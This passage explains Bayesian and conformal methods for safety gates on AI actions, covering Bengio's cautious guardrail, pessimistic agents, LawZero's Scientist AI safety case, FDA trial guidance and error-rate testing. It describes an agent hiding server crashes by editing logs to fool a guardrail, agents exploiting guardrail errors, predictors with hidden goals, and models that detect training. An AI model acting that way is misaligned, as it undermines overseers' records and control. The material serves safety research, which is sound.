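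The software also has to find the plausible theories. Random draws from the posterior can easily miss an improbable theory, which may be the only one that predicts a disaster. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right list of theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. They suggest training neural networks to estimate the posterior and search for cautious theories, but these networks would also make errors.

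### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards it has to learn. Each of the ten arms had a known set of up to ten features. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that appeared on a single hidden list, and each actual reward varied around this average with a standard deviation of 1.

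If a reward exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The limit was roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode. An arm with exactly that average would explode half the time, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. Episodes lasted up to 25 steps, and the agent initially treated all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. The table summarises the results for 10,000 episodes, where C is the highest risk a guardrail allows.

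| Guardrail | Risk it compares with C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Average over the posterior | No deaths at small C, frequent deaths at larger C |
| Bound for independent data | Harm under the theory with the highest product | Very cautious, like the next guardrail with a low α |
| Bound for dependent data | Highest harm among the theories kept | Low α: almost everything blocked, few deaths, little reward. High α: few actions blocked, frequent deaths |
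| Cheating | True risk | Almost no deaths at small C, many at C = 10% |

Even the cheating guardrail, which had access to the hidden list, failed at C = 10%, because 25 actions that each have a 10% risk cause an explosion 93% of the time.

With an intermediate α, the cautious guardrail performed much like the averaging one, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer it. But the set-up favoured averaging, because the hidden list was drawn from the agent's prior and the posterior over 1,024 lists is easy to compute. Caution should help most when the prior is wrong, which the experiment didn't test.

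Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the cautious guardrail overestimated the true risk. With 1,024 equally likely lists, the theory guarantees this at least 90% of the time when α is 1 in 10,000, and guarantees nothing when α is above about 1 in 1,000. At larger values of α, the guardrail overestimated the risk much more often than the theory guaranteed. But when an action's true risk was 50%, a guardrail with a high α usually underestimated it. The overestimates came from less dangerous actions, so the overall frequency obscured the more serious errors on dangerous ones.

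### Harm that nobody records

A guardrail learns about harm from records, which an agent may be able to change. Suppose an agent manages a company's servers and can edit the crash log. One theory is that an entry appears when a server crashes, and another is that it appears when a crash is recorded. As long as the log is accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so the data favour neither and the odds between them stay at their prior value.

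Suppose the agent crashes a server and deletes the log entry. A clean log had only a 10% chance under the first theory but was almost certain under the second, which allowed for the deletion. The clean log therefore shifts the odds by about 10 to 1 towards the second theory, that only records matter. If the theories started with equal weight, five such cover-ups would reduce the first theory's probability to about 1 in 100,000. An averaging guardrail would then assign almost no risk to crashing another server and hiding it.

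The cautious guardrail is a partial remedy. If α is low enough, it will probably keep both theories on its list until the log first fails. It can then block the first tampering attempt, provided the theory about real crashes also counts tampering as harm. But someone has to make sure that theory does, and the result doesn't cover what happens after a first attempt succeeds.

An agent could also learn to exploit errors in the guardrail's estimates. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems. The agent needn't intend any harm, since training that rewards it for completing tasks could teach it which plans the guardrail permits.

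### Pessimism with a mentor

Overcaution is another open problem. Some simple theories that wrongly treat harmless actions as harmful may remain consistent with any amount of data. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, an approach Cohen and Hutter developed in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020).

The pessimistic agent plans cautiously without a separate guardrail. It considers the most probable models of the world, adding them until they cover a fraction β of the posterior, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It can also hand a decision to its mentor, and does so more often when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than the pessimistic plan. It always does so when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

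Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has never happened before, even if nobody has told it which events are bad. For any such event E, consider a model that matches the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Before E happens, the data can't distinguish this doomsday model from the truth, so their relative weights never change. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the doomsday model in view and avoids E. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

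1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior of the true model and c is the prior of the doomsday model divided by w. If w is 1 in 1,000 and c is 1 in 100, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 99.99999%. If the mentor first acts for long enough to raise the weight of the true model to 50%, a β of 99.995% is enough.

This approach doesn't need a definition of harm or a record of it. Tampering with a log for the first time is also an unprecedented event, so the theorem covers it if a program within the agent's computing limits can check whether it has happened. But the theorem also applies to good events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented disaster may also avoid curing a disease that has never been cured.

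In the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. Cohen and Hutter can't say when either will happen. They also assume that one of the agent's models of the world is true. Their agent is practical to compute only when the set of models is very simple.

### When the truth is not among the theories

Realizability is the assumption that the true world has a prior above zero. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain that Bayesian prediction retains some value without it. If predictions are scored by the log of the probability they gave to what happened, a Bayesian system's total score falls short of that of any theory it considers by at most ln(1/prior), where the prior is that theory's. For a theory with a prior of 1 in 1,024, the maximum shortfall is about 6.9 over the whole life of the system. But this bound doesn't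 help a guardrail if every theory it considers underestimates the same danger.

An agent's list of hypotheses is unlikely to include a complete and accurate description of the world, because the world contains the agent itself and others at least as complex. Infra-Bayesianism tries to avoid this problem by allowing hypotheses that describe the world only partly. One such hypothesis might be that a plan's risk of failure is between 1% and 30%, with no probabilities assigned within that range. Uncertainty without probabilities is called Knightian uncertainty.

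Suppose a plan is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and a safe alternative is always worth 0.8. A Bayesian agent with a flat prior on the risk of failure between 1% and 30% values the plan at 0.845 and chooses it. An infra-Bayesian agent with the same range values the plan at its worst case, 0.7, and chooses the safe alternative. As long as the risk stays in the range, 0.7 is a valid lower limit, even if the risk changes from day to day for reasons nobody has modelled. If the risk can reach 50%, the guarantee fails. Widening the range prevents this but makes the agent reject more plans.

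Agents that plan for the worst case can end up abandoning their own plans when new data arrive. The infra-Bayesian update rule prevents this by keeping track of the value that a plan would have had in the possibilities that the data have ruled out. Each way of evaluating a plan consists of a probability distribution μ, a weight λ and a constant b, and gives a plan with payoff f the value

λ × (average of f under μ) + b

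When an observation rules out some possibilities, their contribution moves from the first term into b. The agent then evaluates the plan in each of its ways and uses the lowest value.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian agent. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret (the reward lost by not following the best possible policy) than standard learning agents. This is encouraging but unsurprising, since the agent was designed for the worst case. The agent handles only problems that have a finite number of outcomes and in which its actions don't change the situation it faces next.

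Aryal and colleagues also tested it on Newcomb's problem, where the agent's payoff depends on an earlier prediction of its choice, and it found the best strategy. A similar difficulty arises for a guardrail when people know its rule and adapt to it.

Mathematical work on such agents is further along than the software. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves bounds on regret for bandits whose arms each have a set of possible distributions instead of a single one, but leaves open when an algorithm can achieve low regret efficiently. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes models that predict the result of only one recommended action in each situation. Such models resemble the partial explanations on which Bengio and colleagues want to base their guardrail's bound, because a full theory of the world would be too large to use.

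### Guaranteed safe AI

Bengio and colleagues present their guardrail as a possible part of "guaranteed safe AI", a research programme that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. A guaranteed safe system would have a model of the world, a specification of unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether an action could lead to those outcomes. The cautious bound would serve as the verifier. Bengio and colleagues say it is an open question whether the programme can succeed.

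A common objection is that a guarantee can be no better than the model and the specification behind it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) also proves a limit on any verifier. If a language model can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one only if an algorithm can always decide whether an output breaks the policy. Without such an algorithm, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones.

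This result rules out a general guarantee of perfection, but it doesn't refute the cautious bound, which allows a small chance of failure and any number of false blocks. It also doesn't show how often errors would occur in practice.

Critics also doubt that the programme can produce a useful system in time, because commercial models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. A guardrail that works with existing models would partly address this objection.

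### LawZero's Scientist AI

TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. Its design, called Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true.

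LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes training data that present measurements, program results and mathematical proofs as facts, and almost everything else as a record that someone made a claim. The predictor must then infer whether the claim is true. This would help with unrecorded harm when the record is a person's report, because the data would contain "the operator reported no crash" rather than "no crash occurred". A faulty or compromised sensor is harder to handle, because its readings could enter the data as facts.

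LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. Before releasing this answer, the system estimates how likely the release is to cause harm, compared with withholding it. That estimate is 30%, so the system withholds the answer.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal safety case. Its guardrail uses the predictor's own estimate of harm, which approximates the average over the posterior, rather than searching for the most cautious plausible theory. A conservative threshold allows for errors. The guardrail blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm by at least a set amount.

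That rule can give odd results when harm is already likely. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail blocks an answer that raises the risk from 1 in a million to 3 in a million, but permits one that raises it from 30% to 50%. An operator who weighs expected losses would care far more about the second. The rule also treats withholding an answer as the safe choice, which it may not be in a medical emergency.

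The main theorem in the safety case is about a different danger, that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals that deliberately underestimates harm. The probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most

C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised predictors with similar training losses. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because the training never rewards a predictor for what happens after it gives an answer.

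They argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a chatbot harms 100 users through 100 conversational turns each, and the guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of predictors made each error, independently of the others, only 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. Bengio and colleagues stress that the example is rough and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors could easily be related, since a predictor that wrongly rated flattery as harmless might misjudge thousands of turns for that reason.

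Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors and searching those with similar losses for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R is large, but R could still be large if the search found none.

The theorem also measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, not by actual outcomes, so it doesn't cover hazards that don't show up in the data. The safety case excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and adversarial queries, and defers agents built on the predictor to later work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety case as a formal one that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. An honest predictor could therefore satisfy the theorem and still give a false pass because of a bad prior, a missing cause or a change in conditions.

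Little experimental evidence is available so far. The safety case leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale. None of the three works on LawZero's research page in November 2026 tested a guardrail, though the list may be incomplete, since it left out the safety case.

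One of those works did report experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models could detect, often with perfect accuracy, when researchers had masked parts of their internal activity or added noise to it. Developers have used such masking during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could tell when it is being trained. If it could, its behaviour during training might be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

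## Testing the gate as a whole

A gate can fail because of its prior, its likelihood, its sampling software or its threshold, and checking one of these reveals little about the others. An operator can instead test the complete gate on cases with known answers and count its false passes and false blocks. This catches errors from any source if the test cases include the conditions that cause them.

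### Simulating error rates

When there are too few real cases, the operator can simulate them:

1. Choose a range of possible truths. Some should be likely under the prior, some unlikely, and some should break the model's assumptions.
2. Generate data from each truth in the form the gate would receive, with the same noise, gaps and stopping rule.
3. Run the gate on those data exactly as it would run in use.
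4. Repeat this thousands of times for each truth, and count how often the gate permits a harmful action or blocks a harmless one.

Suppose the company with the restart script ends human supervision after 98 restarts if the posterior probability of a failure rate above 5% is less than 5%. With a flat prior, this allows at most one failure. In the last row of the table, restarts are not independent, though the model assumes they are. The overall failure rate is still 8%, but a restart that follows a failure has an 80% chance of failing.

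| True failure rate | Chance that the gate ends supervision | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 26% false blocks |
| 2% | 41% | 59% false blocks |
| 6% | 1.7% | 1.7% false passes |
| 8% | 0.3% | 0.3% false passes |
| 8%, in runs | 23% | 23% false passes |

When failures come in runs, long stretches without a failure are common, so the gate ends supervision of a bad script more than 80 times as often as the model implies. The gate also rejects most scripts with a 2% failure rate, which the company might not have guessed from the rule.

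This gate's error rate can be calculated exactly, but most gates are too complex for that and need simulation. With 10,000 simulated runs, an estimated error rate of 2.5% is accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

### What the FDA asks of drug trials

Clinical trials have the most developed rules for such tests. In 2022, the FDA promised the drug industry guidance on Bayesian methods, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). It published a draft in January 2026 and invited comments for 60 days. The FDA labels the draft non-binding and "not for implementation", and does not appear to have issued a final version.

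In its draft, the FDA asks sponsors to specify the prior before the trial and justify it. If the prior borrows from earlier studies, sponsors should list the sources they used and those they left out, including any that suggest the drug might not work. They should express the prior's influence as an equivalent number of patients and show how the conclusion changes under other reasonable priors. When error rates come from simulation, the FDA asks for the code as well as the results.

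The draft also distinguishes two priors that are easily confused in a simulation: the analysis prior, which the gate uses, and the design prior, which generates the simulated true values. If they are the same, the gate's probabilities are calibrated by construction, so the simulation can't expose a bad prior. The FDA therefore recommends trying several design priors, including pessimistic ones.

Suppose a drug improved symptoms by 0.3 standard deviations in a trial of 400 adults, and the sponsor now tests it on 100 children. Each trial gives half its patients a placebo. The trial in children succeeds if the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 97.5%. The sponsor can include the adult data in this analysis by counting each adult as a fraction of a child, a method known as a power prior. The last column assumes that 1 in 5 such drugs has no effect in children and the rest work as well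 as they do in adults.

| Weight of each adult | Success if the drug has no effect in children | Success if it works as well as in adults | Share of successes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 32% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 4.3% | 41% | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 59% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% | 19% |

If the adult results get full weight, the trial in children hardly affects the decision. The FDA warns that undiscounted adult results would often meet the success criterion on their own. A weight of 0.25 nearly doubles the chance of recognising a drug that works, and the share of successes that are wrong stays small, at 4.1%. But that share depends on the design prior, and it rises to 15% if half of the drugs tested have no effect in children.

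The FDA advises against using the second column, the classical false positive rate, to measure how much a prior borrows. It argues that a prior built on evidence of a benefit already assumes the drug has some effect, so it is inconsistent to judge that prior by what happens when the drug has none. This is reasonable for measuring influence, but less so for judging safety, because the assumption of a benefit most needs testing. The draft allows for this by asking sponsors to simulate cases where the prior and the data conflict, including one where the drug has no effect. It also describes priors that borrow less when the new data disagree with the old.

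Greenland, an epidemiologist quoted by Undark, worries that the policy lets researchers steer results towards the outcome they want. By contrast, the trade group BIO asked the FDA not to demand more documentation for Bayesian trials than for traditional ones, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. BIO also asked the FDA to clarify when it expects sponsors to limit the classical false positive rate.

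### Choosing a threshold by simulation

A simulation can also set the threshold. Ross (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*, does this for a monitor that uses the times between a machine's failures to compute the probability that the machine is currently working normally. The monitor raises an alarm when that probability falls below the threshold.

Ross simulated 50 reference readings from a healthy machine and computed the posterior for its failure rate. He then drew a rate from that posterior, simulated 200 more readings and recorded the monitor's probability after each one. After 1,000 repetitions, he set the threshold at 0.485, the value that gave an average of one false alarm per 200 readings.

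The same target led to thresholds from 0.035 to 0.65 with other priors and smaller reference samples, and to about 0.99 for a monitor of slowly drifting defect rates. A posterior probability of 0.6 would trigger an alarm in some of these systems but not in others. An operator who copied a threshold from one system to another could get a very different rate of false alarms.

Ross then tested the first monitor under less favourable conditions without changing its threshold. When the failure rate suddenly quadrupled, the alarm came after an average of 6.57 readings. Mixing readings from a faulty machine into the reference sample raised this average to 6.92 at 5% contamination and 7.23 at 10%. The monitor missed no faults at either level. This is encouraging, but the test contaminated only the reference sample, not the readings the monitor later received.

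The monitor did much worse when the failure rate halved instead of rising. It missed this change in 77% of runs the first time and 44% the second, because its prior for abnormal behaviour favoured higher failure rates. Missing an improvement might not matter in a factory, but a gate would miss a new danger in the same way if its prior favoured other kinds of danger.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses real cases with known outcomes instead of simulated ones. Suppose a delivery drone's model has predicted 99 past landing distances, and the operator wants an interval that contains the next distance 90% of the time. The operator ranks the 99 prediction errors by size and takes the 90th smallest. The interval is the new prediction plus or minus that error.

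This works because the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the cut-off. In general, with n past cases and a permitted miss rate α, the cut-off is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Independent cases from one unchanging process meet this condition. The model doesn't have to be correct, and a bad one only makes the interval wider.

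Conformal prediction can also give a Bayesian model correct coverage even if its posterior is wrong. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) ranks outcomes by posterior predictive density and uses past cases to set the density below which an outcome is left out of the prediction set.

Conformal risk control extends the method from missed outcomes to other losses. The gate needs a setting that makes it stricter, and a stricter setting must never increase the loss. If the largest possible loss is M, the operator chooses the least strict setting that satisfies

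(sum of losses on n past cases + M) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The formula in effect adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. If a false pass has a loss of 1 and any other outcome a loss of 0, a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 9,999 past cases with no false passes, or 19,999 with one false pass. The flat prior earlier required the same number of successful restarts, 9,999, so avoiding an explicit prior hasn't reduced the need for data.

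The guarantee weakens when conditions change. If the total variation distance between the old and new conditions is ε, the probability of any event can differ by at most ε, so the limit on the miss rate rises from α to α + ε. A shift of 1% raises a 10% limit only to 11%, but it raises a gate's limit of 1 in 10,000 about a hundredfold.

### What an average guarantee leaves open

Conformal guarantees also average over the sets of past cases that an operator might have collected. An operator has only one set, which may be misleading. Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, address this by computing a distribution for the gate's future average loss.

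Snell and Griffiths arrange the observed losses from smallest to largest and ask what share of future cases will fall between each neighbouring pair. Nobody knows these shares, but their joint distribution is the same whatever process produced the losses. They then treat every future case in a gap as if it had the higher of the two losses, which gives a cautious distribution for the average loss. The mean of this distribution is the left side of the formula above. They require a 95% probability that the average loss is below the limit, instead of requiring only that the mean is below it.

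They compared the two rules over 10,000 random sets of past cases. With artificial data and only ten past cases, conformal risk control chose a setting whose true risk exceeded the limit 21% of the time, compared with 0.11% for their rule. On a task of labelling objects in photographs, with 1,000 past cases, the figures were 44% and 5%. Their rule used slightly more labels per photograph on that task, an average of 3.04 instead of 2.93. It was more overcautious with ten cases, reducing the average risk to 0.18 when the limit was 0.4.

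For a record of n cases without failures, the probability that the true risk is at most α equals 1 − (1 − α)^n. The 9,999 clean cases give only a 63% probability that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000. Reaching 95% takes 29,956 clean cases. Snell and Griffiths still assume that future cases come from the same process as past ones.

Neither rule protects against a small group of dangerous actions. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 belongs to a type that always does harm, and all the others are harmless. A gate that permits everything has an average risk of 0.1%, well below a 1% limit, even though it lets every dangerous action through.

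A separate guarantee for harmful actions would fix this, but it requires examples of harmful actions. The operator needs at least 99 examples to ensure that the gate catches 99% of harmful actions on average. With fewer, the method has to block everything. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, the operator would have to label about 99,000 actions to find 99 harmful ones. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) develops conformal methods for grouped data, but someone still has to know which groups matter.

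### Gates that can wait

So far we have assumed that the gate must either permit or block an action, but it can often gather more evidence first. This is worth doing if the result could improve the decision enough to justify the time and resources required.

Suppose permitting a harmless action gains 1, permitting a harmful one loses 99, and blocking either one gains 0. The threshold for blocking is then a 1% probability of harm. If the gate computes a 2% probability, permitting the action has an expected value of 0.98 − 1.98 = −1, so a gate that can only permit or block will block it.

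For a cost of 0.1, the gate could run a test that flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. If it permits the action only when the test is clear, the expected value is

0.98 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.02 × 0.10 × 99 = 0.733

The information is therefore worth 0.733 before its cost and 0.633 after it. Repeating the calculation for other probabilities shows when the test is worthwhile:

| Probability of harm before the test | Best choice |
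|---|---|
| Below 0.17% | Permit now |
| 0.17% to 7.8% | Test first |
| Above 7.8% | Block now |

The wide middle range makes the gate tolerant of errors. If the true probability is 2% but the gate computes 0.5% or 6%, it still runs the test and then makes the same decision as it would have at 2%. If it is overconfident and computes 0.1%, it permits the action without running the test that would have corrected the error, and the average result is −1 instead of 0.633.

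*Gather or Act?* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026) examines such choices in a simulated chemical plant. In its main example, a group of sensor readings stops changing. The cause is either a failed network link, which takes about 40 minutes to repair, or a frozen electronic module, which takes about an hour to replace. Tracing the link takes two minutes and shows which fault it is, but the plant is drifting towards a shutdown and evidence stays valid only for a limited time.

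At each of 9,908 decision points, the simulator tried every available action from the same starting point. When Mohammadi Ruzbahani scored the actions using the true cause, gathering evidence was best in only 1.1% to 1.3% of decisions, because investigating wastes time when the cause is already known. He then simulated the other possible cause as well and weighted the two results by the posterior probabilities of the causes. With this scoring, gathering evidence was best in 15.5% of the ambiguous decisions in a natural mix of incidents, and in 33.1% in harder incidents without a backup channel.

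On the harder incidents, a decision rule trained on the weighted scores had 11% lower regret than the same rule trained on scores that used the true cause. Regret is the extra cost compared with the best action tried. The advantage persisted under moderate errors in the posterior. Training on scores that treated one cause as certain did worse than training on the true cause, consistent with the calculation above. In the natural mix of incidents, the weighted scores' advantage was small and not statistically significant.

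The incidents were simulated faults, not attacks, and an adversary who forged evidence would violate the method's assumptions. The study also shows that, in tests on past cases, judging each decision by what would have been best in hindsight makes a gate that pauses to investigate look needlessly slow.

### Do error rates belong in a Bayesian analysis?

Some Bayesians object to judging a gate by simulated error rates at all. Harrell, in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, points out that classical error rates describe what might happen under unverifiable assumptions about the treatment effect. A decision maker wants to know whether this drug works given these data, and the posterior directly gives the probability that it does.

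Limits on error rates can also conflict with Bayesian updating. Suppose two companies test the same feature with a flat prior and get identical data, with an estimate 2.2 standard errors above zero. Both companies' posterior probability of a benefit is 98.6%. One company planned a single check, and the other has just made the last of ten. To keep the chance of passing a useless feature at 2.5%, the first needs a threshold of 97.5% and the second about 99.5%. Only the first releases the feature, although both have the same evidence, beliefs and costs, so at least one of them isn't minimising its expected loss. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, calls it discouraging that the FDA draft's first method for setting thresholds is to limit classical errors, and warns that mixing the two approaches can lead to a mess.

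But the posterior is the right guide only if the prior and the likelihood are right, and updating can't test whether they are. Simulation can show how much damage a particular mistake would do. In the example above, the mistake is probably the flat prior, since hardly anyone believes that huge benefits are as plausible as small ones. The FDA notes that a sceptical prior can control early false positives without changing the threshold, because stronger evidence is then needed to reach it when there are few data. The companies could then use the same rule and still have an acceptable error rate.

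Harrell's own proposal also uses simulation. He would draw many treatment effects, simulate a trial for each, and calculate how often the conclusions are correct when the analyst and the reviewer hold different priors. *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026) welcomes the draft partly because it is the first from the FDA to propose purely Bayesian measures of this kind.

The two checks therefore serve different purposes, and a gate needs both. Simulations cover only what someone thought to include, so, like posterior predictive checks, they won't reveal an omitted variable unless the simulated truths contain one. Greenland's worry about priors also applies to scenarios, since a developer can choose those in which the gate performs well. An outside reviewer should choose at least some of the scenarios and see the results for each one as well as the average.

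### Too few real failures

Someone must eventually check the gate against actual outcomes, but data on rare disasters are scarce. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a gate's permitted actions is expected to cause harm, and the operator wants to detect a true rate twice as high. Keeping the chance of a wrong verdict below 5% in either direction takes about 170,000 permitted actions. About 17 of them would cause harm if the gate performs as expected, and about 34 if the rate is twice as high. For many kinds of disaster, nobody would let a test run that long.

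Testing whether the gate catches harmful actions takes fewer cases, but every one has to involve a harmful action. The table shows the highest miss rate that the evidence can't rule out with 95% confidence if the gate has caught every case.

| Harmful cases, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Carpenter and colleagues counted only one accidental satellite collision that an operator's decision could have prevented. A gate that would have caught that collision could still miss almost all others.

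Operators can test a gate on more harmful actions by planting them, as security teams do when they send staff fake phishing e-mails. If a gate blocks all 299 planted actions, its operator can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of actions like those. This bound applies to real harmful actions only if they are exchangeable with the planted ones, which is hardest to establish for dangers that nobody has seen. Near misses are more realistic than planted actions and more common than disasters, but using them requires an assumption about how often a near miss becomes a disaster. Estimating deaths from injuries in the record of driverless cars requires the same kind of assumption.
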